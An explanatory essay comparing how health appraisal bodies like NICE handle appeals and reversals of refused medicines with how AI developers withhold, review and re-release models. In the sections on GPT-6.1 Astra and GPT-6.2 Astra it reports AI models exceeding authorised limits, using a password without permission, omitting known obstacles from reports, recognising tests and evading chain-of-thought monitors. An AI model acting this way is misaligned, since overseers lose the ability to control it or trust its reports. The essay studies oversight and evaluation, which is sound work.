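The FDA posted 14 more letters on 10 July, days after confirming the pause to Fierce Biotech. But in November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication appeared to have stopped again. The public can no longer count on seeing a new refusal letter soon after the FDA sends it. The agency has asked for explicit legal authority to publish the letters and plans a formal rule, according to Craven. An AI developer publishing a record of its own decision does not face this legal obstacle, because it is free to disclose its own commercial secrets. A regulator that wanted to publish records from every developer would need clear powers to do so and a procedure for settling redaction disputes before publication.

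## Who can question the decision

A reader who finds a mistake in a published record needs someone with the authority to correct it. Health systems have procedures for requesting such corrections. Several appraisal bodies cite the same theory of what an organisation owes people whose requests it refuses.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the theory in the 1990s, when they were studying how American health insurers decided which treatments to cover. Reasonable people disagree about how to share out limited care. Some would put the sickest patients first, for example, and others the patients who would gain most. Daniels and Sabin doubted that anyone would find a principle to settle such disputes, so they asked what would make a refusal legitimate even to people who thought it was wrong. Their answer, "accountability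 for reasonableness", has four conditions:

- Publicity: the organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

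OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra met part of this standard. The company gave its reasons to journalists, and most people would agree that it is relevant whether a model stays within its instructions. But outsiders had no way to challenge the decision, and nobody was responsible for making sure they could.

The main criticism of the theory is that a fair procedure can still produce a bad decision. A committee could publish its reasons, hear every objection and still refuse a treatment to people with a strong claim to it. The relevance condition does little to prevent this, because cost, severity and the lack of alternatives are all relevant and the theory does not specify how much each should count. Defenders of the theory can reply that people need a procedure because they disagree about the right answer, and that appeals catch some of the mistakes. That reply works only if those hearing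 an appeal can review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure.

### Appeals in England, Scotland and Australia

Before NICE refuses a medicine, the company, patient groups and professional bodies have normally commented on at least one draft. These organisations, which NICE calls consultees, then have 15 working days to appeal. NICE's *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals* lists the permitted grounds. An appellant can argue that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable in the light of the evidence. Showing that another committee might have decided differently is not enough. Individual patients can appeal only through an organisation.

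Between March 2019 and March 2024, NICE published 416 pieces of guidance and received appeals on 30, of which 23 concerned refusals. Since June 2025, consultees considering an appeal against a positive recommendation have had to notify NICE within five working days, so that patients can get approved treatments two weeks sooner. Three of the four patient groups that responded to this change when it was proposed opposed it. Consultees still have the full 15 days to decide whether to challenge a refusal. For a dangerous AI model, it would make more sense to give the extra time to people who object to its release, because a release may do irreversible harm.

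NICE uses a different process, called resolution, for some of its guidance on devices, and a complaint about a hospital AI tool would probably follow that route. In an assessment of products already in NHS use, NICE reported that a resolution panel had upheld a complaint about the wording of the recommendation. The panel also advised the committee to look again at how it had judged value for money and searched for evidence.

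In Scotland, a company can ask an independent panel to reassess its original submission to the Scottish Medicines Consortium (SMC). If the draft advice is negative for a medicine used at the end of life or for a rare condition, the company can also request a meeting where patient groups and doctors describe benefits that the QALY calculation may have missed. The SMC considers their account before it decides.

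Australia introduced independent review of refusals under its 2004 trade agreement with the United States. An outside expert examines the disputed points, using only the evidence that the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) already had, and the PBAC then reconsiders. Companies rarely request this review, probably because a new submission lets them add evidence or lower the price. Neither the Australian reviewer nor a NICE appeal panel can approve a drug.

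### The dispute over lecanemab and donanemab

In June 2025 NICE rejected two Alzheimer's drugs, Eisai's lecanemab and Eli Lilly's donanemab, for the third time. About 70,000 adults in England would have been eligible for them, according to The Independent. NICE accepted that the drugs delayed progression from mild to moderate disease by four to six months, as Pharmaceutical Technology reported, but thought this benefit too small to justify the cost of buying and giving them.

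In October 2024, NICE put donanemab's cost per QALY at five to six times its normal limit. That limit was then usually £20,000 to £30,000, so the estimate was between £100,000 and £180,000. For lecanemab, the committee found that every estimate was significantly above the acceptable range, whichever side's infusion cost it used.

Both companies appealed. A panel of five heard Eisai's appeal by video on 13 January 2026, with members of the public watching, and Lilly's the next day. The panel had a chair, a non-executive director of NICE, and representatives of industry, the health service and the public. NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* gives the panel's decision on each of Eisai's seven points.

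| Eisai's complaint | Decision | The panel's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of NHS England's infusion costs arrived four working days before the committee's last meeting | Upheld | The figures were decisive, and Eisai had too little time to reply in full |
| The committee did not explain why it rejected Eisai's own infusion costs | Dismissed | Readers of the guidance could understand the reasons |
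| The committee disregarded trial evidence on disease progression and treated donanemab differently | Dismissed | The drugs had different trials and different assessment groups |
| The quality-of-life values for carers were wrong | Upheld | The committee knew that its method grossly underestimated the effect on carers |
| Harms on the committee's list, such as "false hope", had no evidence behind them | Dismissed | Consultees had raised them, and they made no material difference |
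| The assumption about how quickly the benefit fades was arbitrary | Dismissed | The committee had weighed the limits of the data |
| The committee used £250 for a genetic test that costs £41.10 in Scotland | Dismissed | The test had very little effect on the result |

The infusion costs mattered because patients receive lecanemab through a drip every two weeks. At the £432 per infusion that the committee adopted, a year of infusions costs about £11,200, excluding the drug itself. Eisai had asked for the basis of NHS England's figures during both consultations. After its second meeting, the committee had still not chosen between Eisai's estimate and NHS England's. It chose NHS England's after receiving a document explaining the figures, in which Eisai later found errors.

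NICE's staff argued that neither estimate would have made lecanemab cost-effective. Eisai's lawyer replied that the effect on the result was irrelevant to whether the procedure was fair, and the panel upheld the complaint. But the panel gave the small effect on the result as a reason to dismiss the complaint about the genetic test. The two decisions are compatible because Eisai had complained of unfairness about the infusion costs and of an unreasonable conclusion about the test.

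Eisai's complaint about carers dealt more with the substance of the decision. The committee had used a British study based on the EQ-5D questionnaire, in which, Eisai said, 38% of carers reported perfect health whatever the stage of the patient's disease. To compensate, the committee multiplied the effect on carers by 1.8. Eisai objected that multiplying an inadequate figure would not make it adequate. The panel agreed that the adjustment was not enough and called it illogical to keep using the questionnaire. A NICE appeal can therefore correct a poor choice of evidence as well as a procedural fault, which partly answers the critics of Daniels and Sabin.

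Lilly won its appeal on similar points and on two others, according to Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals*. The company had been unable to respond to the external assessment group's criticism of its long-term data, and the committee had not tested how including the cost of unpaid care would change the result.

The panel sent both appraisals back to the committee. NICE opened a new consultation on 31 March 2026 (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer’s treatments donanemab and lecanemab*), and the committee met on 8 July. By the end of that month, Lilly was in talks with NICE, and Eisai was discussing a commercial agreement with NHS England, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. On 9 November the NHS was still not routinely funding either drug. BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends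 Dementia Drug Block* reported that the former prime minister had joined 48 dementia specialists and former health ministers in calling for a dedicated fund. In Spain, the health ministry's pricing committee dismissed the same two companies' objections in October, according to Redacción Médica's *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer* (2026).

Nearly 17 months after the refusal, the companies had won a fairer hearing, but patients had not gained access to the drugs. Better values for carers would have to change the result enormously to bring a ratio of £100,000 or more within NICE's range, so a price cut probably matters more. The drugs are for people in the early stages of the disease, so someone who qualified in June 2025 may have become too ill for them during the delay. Eisai cannot appeal against the panel's decision, but it will have three months after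 NICE publishes final guidance to ask the High Court for permission to seek judicial review.

### Who can challenge an AI developer

People who lose out when a developer withholds a model have no comparable right to question the decision. A customer can complain or buy from a competitor. A researcher can ask for access, but the company can refuse without giving a reason. A patient whom the model might have helped has no contract with the developer. People who object to a release are in a stronger position, because anyone the model harms can sue and regulators can investigate.

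Inside the company, the people who review these decisions also focus on releases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs before deployment. The 2025 agreement with two state attorneys general that allowed OpenAI to restructure lets the board's Safety and Security Committee halt a release. The committee has no stated power to order a release and no stated duty to hear someone who thinks a refusal was wrong.

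*Not For Private Gain* describes safety as the one narrow area where the nonprofit foundation kept total control of the company. In principle this should help people who object to a refusal, since the foundation's mission is to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity, and a useful model benefits very few people if it isn't released. However, few of the foundation's directors are independent of the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a site critical of the company, only two of the 11 sit solely on the foundation's board. One is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The overlap between the boards is a bigger worry when the company wants to release a risky model, but it also matters if the company cites safety to justify a decision it made for commercial reasons.

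Staff know more than outsiders about what a company withholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. The company must update the employee every month and tell its directors about the reports at least once a quarter. An engineer may therefore have a protected route to the board to report a model they think is too dangerous to release, but has to rely on whatever ordinary channels the company provides to argue that it shelved a safe and useful model because of a faulty test.

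### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside assessors could examine both kinds of mistake. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

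METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But a reviewer whose findings were worse for Anthropic would have had no guarantee of the same treatment.

Two weeks later, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much better access, including extensive data that Anthropic had not made public. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material.

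These reviews can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. NICE's external assessment groups have a similar role, but a drug company cannot decline their review once it submits its evidence.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on their announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

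| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
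| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception and manipulation | A report on released models only |

Transluce has published the clearest rules on disputes. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff first take a disagreement over access or redactions to their contact at OpenAI. They can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise it with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff who take part and makes the final decision on what they can see.

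Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible if a finding would help attackers, though a company could also use this to delay bad news.

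Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance, so an employee with a serious complaint would probably stay silent.

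OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce accepts that its access is not "employee-like" but treats the pilot as a first step, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. However, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo had said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

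### Can an assessor examine a refusal?

These programmes mostly test claims that a model is safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. A company that withholds a model makes no safety claim about it, so an assessor with this remit has no reason to check whether the company's tests were too strict or whether it considered a restricted release.

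Even so, a refusal usually depends on facts that an assessor could check. In the invented Harrow record, the biggest uncertainty was whether the test result was a false alarm, which an embedded assessor could settle by running an independent test. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, which was among the reported reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. With the right access, Transluce could judge whether the two unnamed tests measured what OpenAI said they did.

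The public might never learn why OpenAI cancelled a model. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish results about such models. That restriction would presumably also cover a model cancelled before it reached customers. Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI had cancelled a model because of a bad test, but not the customers who were waiting for it.

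Anthropic's practice suggests that such a broad restriction is unnecessary. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how it covers unreleased models, and METR publicly reviewed parts of the report. OpenAI could let assessors publish a short conclusion about a withheld model, such as whether the evidence supported the stated reason for withholding it, and keep the details confidential.

### Does a company owe anyone an appeal?

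One argument against a right of appeal is that an AI company is a private seller, while NICE is a public body that helps to decide how the NHS spends taxpayers' money. NHS patients can seldom get a refused drug any other way, but when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra and could buy other companies' models. Even in medicine, patient organisations can appeal against NICE's decisions but not against a drug company's decision not to submit a product. Another argument is that appeals could be dangerous. Customers with money at stake would press for the release of models that the company had good reason to hold back, and the company might have to describe the danger in detail to answer them properly.

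The law already requires some private companies to hear complaints about their refusals. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must offer a free complaints process to users whose posts or accounts they restrict. American law requires makers of experimental drugs for serious diseases to publish how patients can request early access and the criteria for judging requests, though the companies may still refuse. An AI developer can have more power over its customers than these companies have. The security firms left out of Project Glasswing, for example, could not buy an equally capable model elsewhere.

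The case for allowing appeals is strongest when a developer gives a model to some applicants and refuses others. A rejected applicant has been denied something its competitors received, so it should be able to argue that the developer misapplied its own criteria. The case is much weaker when the developer withholds a model from everyone. Nobody has a right to buy a product that has not been put on sale, and the people who would have benefited are too many and too hard to identify for each to have a hearing.

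A more modest right would still be useful in that case. A developer could accept written objections from customers, researchers and patient groups for a few weeks after publishing its record. As in NICE appeals, they could object that the developer broke its own rules or that its conclusion was unreasonable given the evidence. An outside panel could consider the serious objections. Like the panel that heard the lecanemab appeal, it could identify faults in the decision and send it back to the developer, which would have to answer them before deciding again. The panel would not need the power to order a release.

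## Reopening a decision

An appeal panel asks whether a decision was sound when the committee made it. A sound refusal can become wrong later if a trial finishes, the price falls or the rule changes. Appraisal bodies have separate procedures for these cases.

### Ways back for a refused medicine

NICE used to set a date for considering a review of each piece of guidance, usually three years after publication. Its *Guide to the processes of technology appraisal* (2014), from that period, has a chapter on reviews, with a separate part for drugs in the Cancer Drugs Fund. NICE now relies more on watching for changes that could alter a recommendation, so its 2024 refusal of trastuzumab deruxtecan has no review date. The result of a review matters because the law obliges the NHS to fund a treatment that NICE recommends, normally within three months.

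| Route | What must be new? | Who can start it? | How long does it usually take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE review | Evidence, a price or a change in NHS care that could alter the recommendation | NICE, often after the company approaches it | Weeks if only the price has changed; many months for a full appraisal |
| Scottish resubmission | Evidence, analysis or a price | The company, at any time | Four to five months, or less if only the discount has changed |
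| Australian resubmission | Whatever the committee said was missing | The company | From one meeting to the next, or longer |
| Canadian reconsideration | Nothing; the request must show that the draft does not follow from the evidence | The company or a public drug plan, within ten working days of the draft | A few weeks to a few months |
| Canadian resubmission | Information that answers the committee's objections | Usually the company | About six months |

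Australia's system has the most detailed routes for reconsidering a refused drug. The Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) holds three main meetings a year, and when it refuses a drug, it tells the company which of four routes to take. The choice depends on how hard the remaining problems are to resolve and whether the drug would be a large improvement for patients who urgently need one.

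- **Early resolution** is for such a drug when the remaining problem is simple, such as the price. The committee can decide between its main meetings.
- **Early re-entry** is for other drugs with a simple problem, which go to the next main meeting.
- **Facilitated resolution** is for a drug that patients urgently need but whose problems are harder. The company first attends a workshop with committee members.
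- **Standard re-entry** is for everything else, including any drug that needs new trial data. The company applies about 17 weeks before a meeting, and the drug gets a full evaluation.

A company learns from a refusal roughly how far its product is from approval. An AI developer could similarly sort its refusals by how much work approval would take. A model that failed because a safeguard was unfinished might need only a test of the finished safeguard, while a model that deceived its users might need retraining and a full new set of tests.

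In Canada, a company that thinks the committee misread the evidence can ask for reconsideration before the recommendation becomes final, and a company that later obtains better evidence can make a resubmission. Canada's Drug Agency often recommends a drug on condition that its price falls, and leaves the public drug plans to negotiate. A high price alone is therefore less likely to lead to refusal there than in England.

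### What changed when refused drugs succeeded

Four of NICE's reversals had different causes.

| Drug and use | Refused | Recommended | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memantine, for Alzheimer's disease | 2006, except in clinical studies | 2011 | More evidence and a revised economic model |
| Omalizumab, for severe asthma in children aged 6 to 11 | 2010 | 2013 | A discount and a narrower group of patients |
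| Trastuzumab emtansine, for advanced breast cancer | 2015 | 2017 | A lower confidential price |
| Trastuzumab deruxtecan, for HER2-low breast cancer | 2024 | 2026 | NICE's threshold and its method of valuing quality of life |

Claxton and colleagues found that more research on the drug omalizumab had no value. They were right, but the refusal still did not last. In 2013 NICE recommended the drug, at a discount, only for patients who needed steroid tablets continuously or at least four times a year. These patients had the most to gain, so each dose produced more health, and the discount made it cheaper. Anyone who records that "more evidence is unlikely to help" should therefore also record whether a lower price or a narrower use might.

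The four drugs took between about 19 months and more than four years to succeed. They are not a random sample, and a table of reversals leaves out every drug that was never resubmitted. Statistics on resubmissions can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a body refuses 100 drugs, companies resubmit 40 of them, and 28 succeed. The success rate is 70% for resubmissions but 28% for all refused drugs. Companies resubmit the drugs they expect to succeed, so the 70% rate is a poor guide to the prospects of a drug that its maker has not resubmitted.

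Anyone who compiles such figures for AI will also have the problem of deciding what counts as the same product. Memantine was chemically the same drug in 2011 as in 2006, but a developer that withholds a model usually releases a different one later, with a new name and different training.

### When the rule moves and the evidence does not

NICE's threshold rose in 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, as part of an agreement on drug prices between the British and American governments. The imaginary drug from earlier costs about £33,300 per QALY with a severity weight of 1.2. That was above the range in 2024 and is now within it, although the drug, its price and the trial results have not changed.

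Supporters of the increase could point out that inflation had reduced the real value of the old range, which had not changed for about two decades. Opponents could object that a higher threshold does not make the rest of the NHS less productive. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS produced one extra QALY for about £13,000. On that estimate, spending an extra £20,000 on the imaginary drug would gain 0.5 QALYs and displace about 1.5 elsewhere.

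Old refusals stay in force after the threshold rises until NICE replaces them, as the refusal of trastuzumab deruxtecan did until September 2026. The increase helps only drugs that narrowly exceeded the old threshold. It makes almost no difference to donanemab, whose cost-effectiveness estimate was five to six times NICE's normal limit.

NICE keeps a public history of changes to its appraisal manual. The history page shows that NICE consulted on draft changes in September 2025, published its replies to the comments that December and last updated the manual on 31 March 2026. When NICE added material on health inequalities in May 2025, it kept the previous version online, so a reader can check an old refusal against the rules that applied at the time.

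An AI developer needs the same kind of history to explain a reversal honestly. In the invented Harrow record, the model used a password without permission in 31 of 500 tasks, and the limit was 10. If the developer raised the limit to 35, the model would pass without having become any safer. The developer might have a good reason for raising the limit, but it should state in the new record that the model passed only because the limit changed. It should also check its other records for models that narrowly failed under the old limit, since the argument for the change would apply to them too.

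### GPT-2 and the six-month review

OpenAI's best-known early refusal to release a model came with a promise to revisit the decision. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but published only a version with 124 million. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It said it would discuss the strategy publicly in six months.

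OpenAI kept its promise, releasing a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, together with a six-month report. The report cited research by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. OpenAI had also arranged for researchers at four universities to study the model's misuse, its biases and ways of detecting its output.

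OpenAI released the full model in November and published more findings. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Most of the measured increase had therefore come with the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public. This was a good argument that releasing the full model would add little danger of this kind.

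However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low for the detector to be used alone. If the detector also classified 95% of human writing correctly, and GPT-2 had written 1% of a website's articles, only about 16% of the articles it flagged would be GPT-2's, because human articles are so much more common.

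OpenAI also reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This was weak support for releasing the full model, because the finding came from smaller versions and people who spread fake text try to avoid notice. Refusing to release it would not have achieved much by then, because two graduate students from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August 2019. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing.

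The GPT-2 review had a date, outside researchers and published findings, all of which were missing when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra seven years later. The review's main weakness was that OpenAI had not said in February which findings would lead it to release the model and which to withhold it, so almost any result in November could have supported either choice.

### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

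OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or report what it had done, and the next releases followed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 26 October | OpenAI publishes the card for GPT-6.1 Terra; outside testers receive GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 6 November | The testers receive updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra |
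| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol |

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.1 Terra covers warnings, deception, whether the model respects an automatic review of its actions, and whether it leaves a honeypot (a deliberately tempting target) alone when a hacking exercise is difficult. OpenAI released Terra as an addition to the GPT-6 Astra family, so the release did not reverse the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the two models share a version number.

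It is less clear how to describe GPT-6.2 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the September decision a delay, in which case the delay ended after seven weeks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model, in which case the refusal still stands and customers have a different product. OpenAI's public explanation would have to settle this, but none of the seven highlights Mowshowitz lists from the new system card mentions GPT-6.1 Astra. The highlights that make a comparison with an earlier model use GPT-6 Astra.

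#### Staying within authorised limits

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those in which the model works as an agent. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests, so the new model may have reversed those declines. But OpenAI has not identified the two tests, and they could be exceptions to its finding.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If the test had 300 cases, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 violations in a million similar tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute also observed GPT-6 Astra carrying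 out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations, so the model still exceeded its limits in some cases.

Similar scores may also be weaker evidence of safety for the newer model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. On that view, a newer model that only matches its predecessor's score is probably less safe, because it is better at telling a test from real work.

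#### Reporting honestly

The result on the other reason for the cancellation is clearer and worse, as both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this kind of fault in a separate section and calls it "blocker deception". For example, an agent that could not run half the tests on a program might report that the program was ready without mentioning that those tests had not been run.

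Public evidence shows that GPT-6.2 Astra reported its work less honestly than its predecessor, yet OpenAI did not refuse it, so the company's "bar" does not exclude every model that gets worse in this way. The bar may be a fixed limit, which the cancelled model exceeded and Astra did not. Or OpenAI may weigh a model's faults against its benefits and safeguards, so that better performance elsewhere can make up for a moderate fault. Or it may have lowered the bar. A written limit would resolve most of this uncertainty.

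Safeguards could be a good reason to accept some dishonest reporting. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it monitored the model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers used it with software tools, which took significant computing power. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2 Astra, but in some tests that model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz thinks that, for now, monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning. It is harder to catch a model leaving an obstacle out of its report this way, because the model may take no forbidden action.

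#### A fault that testers saw corrected

Outsiders can follow one of OpenAI's corrections to the new model much more closely. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models tested this way had refused more often. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with all the product's safeguards had refused throughout.

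Readers of this report know what the fault was, who found it, and that the same testers checked the model after OpenAI changed it. SecureBio examined biological risks, not the faults behind the September cancellation. A similar report on honest reporting, from a tester who had seen both Astra models, would show whether OpenAI had made progress.

### What should start a review

A review trigger is a date or event, named in advance, that requires the decision-maker to review the decision. It does not require anyone to release the model. The table gives examples for Harrow 3.1, the fictional agent that used a password without permission.

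| Trigger | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A date | 1 March 2027 | It arrives before there is anything new to consider |
| A test result | The model passes an independent test of equal accuracy | The developer has trained the model to pass |
| A new safeguard | Software that stops the agent from using any password its user has not approved | The agent finds another way in |
| An incident | A similar agent damages a customer's files | People react to one dramatic case and ignore how rare it is |
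| A comparable model elsewhere | A rival sells an agent with the same abilities | The rival may simply have been careless |

Dates are the least informative triggers, but they are the most reliable because somebody has to notice the others. A safety team that has moved on to the next model may not hear about a new safeguard in another department. The record should name someone to watch for each event and set a review date in case that person misses it or leaves.

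The review date also has to suit how quickly the field changes. Three years was a reasonable interval for a drug whose next trial would take that long. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra in seven weeks, so a yearly review would have come after several newer models. A developer could schedule the review for when it expects the evidence that might reverse its decision. If an independent test takes six weeks, the review should come soon after.

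Incidents and test results can also justify a stricter decision. A developer that has given a model to a tenth of its customers should say in advance what would make it withdraw the model, as well as what would make it give the rest access. If it sets conditions only for wider access, the review can only relax the restriction.

### How reviews fail

A date is of little use if the organisation can extend the decision without giving reasons. In June 2020 Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition service to the police for one year, and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress did not pass them, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban until further notice, which left no date to prompt another public decision. Extending the ban may have been right, but Amazon could have set a new date or said which rules would be enough.

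Sometimes a company changes a rule, which reopens every decision that relied on it. In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025. In a post about the new principles, two senior executives wrote about global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Readers could compare the old and new versions, but the post did not explain why each abandoned commitment had been wrong or had become out of date. NICE's published replies to comments on its manual come closer to that kind of explanation.

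Silent reversals are harder to detect. A developer might withhold a capability from one model and include it in the next without mentioning the earlier decision, and only someone who remembered that decision would know to ask what had changed. Giving every withheld capability a permanent name would help, because the later model's system card could then refer to it.

Repeated testing can lower the bar without anyone changing the rule. Suppose that a test catches 90% of harmful models, and that a developer keeps making small changes to a harmful model until it passes. If none of the changes removes the fault and each result is independent, the chance that the model passes at least once in five attempts is:

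1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Suppose an AI system that has not been repaired has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck on a single attempt. Its chance of passing at least once grows with repeated attempts, so a developer that reports only the last result could make a lucky pass look like a repair. Drug companies may also resubmit several times, but the appraisal body has the earlier applications and can see what is different. An AI developer's record should likewise list every attempt, and the final test should be one that the developer did not use while making its changes.

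Finally, a refusal may last simply because nobody is responsible for reviewing it. Google's 2018 decision to withhold general-purpose facial recognition set a condition for release, but it set no review date and named nobody to judge whether the condition had been met. Such failures attract little attention because withholding a harmless model causes no incident. People still lose whatever the model would have done for them, and a later manager will find that loss only in the record's entry on what the refusal gives up.

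### When a rival releases first

Several developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor does not match them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also have acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

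The argument for such clauses is that a refusal protects people only if it keeps the danger away from them. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, withholding another may achieve little, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. A careful company that withholds its model may also lose customers and influence to a careless one. It is better to put the clause in writing because companies under pressure will be tempted to relax their rules anyway, and OpenAI's version at least requires the company to admit publicly that it has done so.

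One objection is that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is a weak limit if the rival has almost no safeguards. Several companies could also relax their rules one after another, each arguing correctly that its own step added little risk, even as the combined increase became large. A company can also seldom see how a rival monitors its users or what the rival's private tests found, and it has a financial reason to assume the rival's safeguards are poor, since that assumption would allow it to sell its own model.

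In health appraisal, a competing product has nearly the opposite effect, making a refusal harder to reverse. If a better drug reaches the NHS after NICE has refused an older one, the older drug must now beat the better one. AI developers should also compare a release with what is already available, because a rival's model reduces both the extra benefit and the extra harm of releasing their own.

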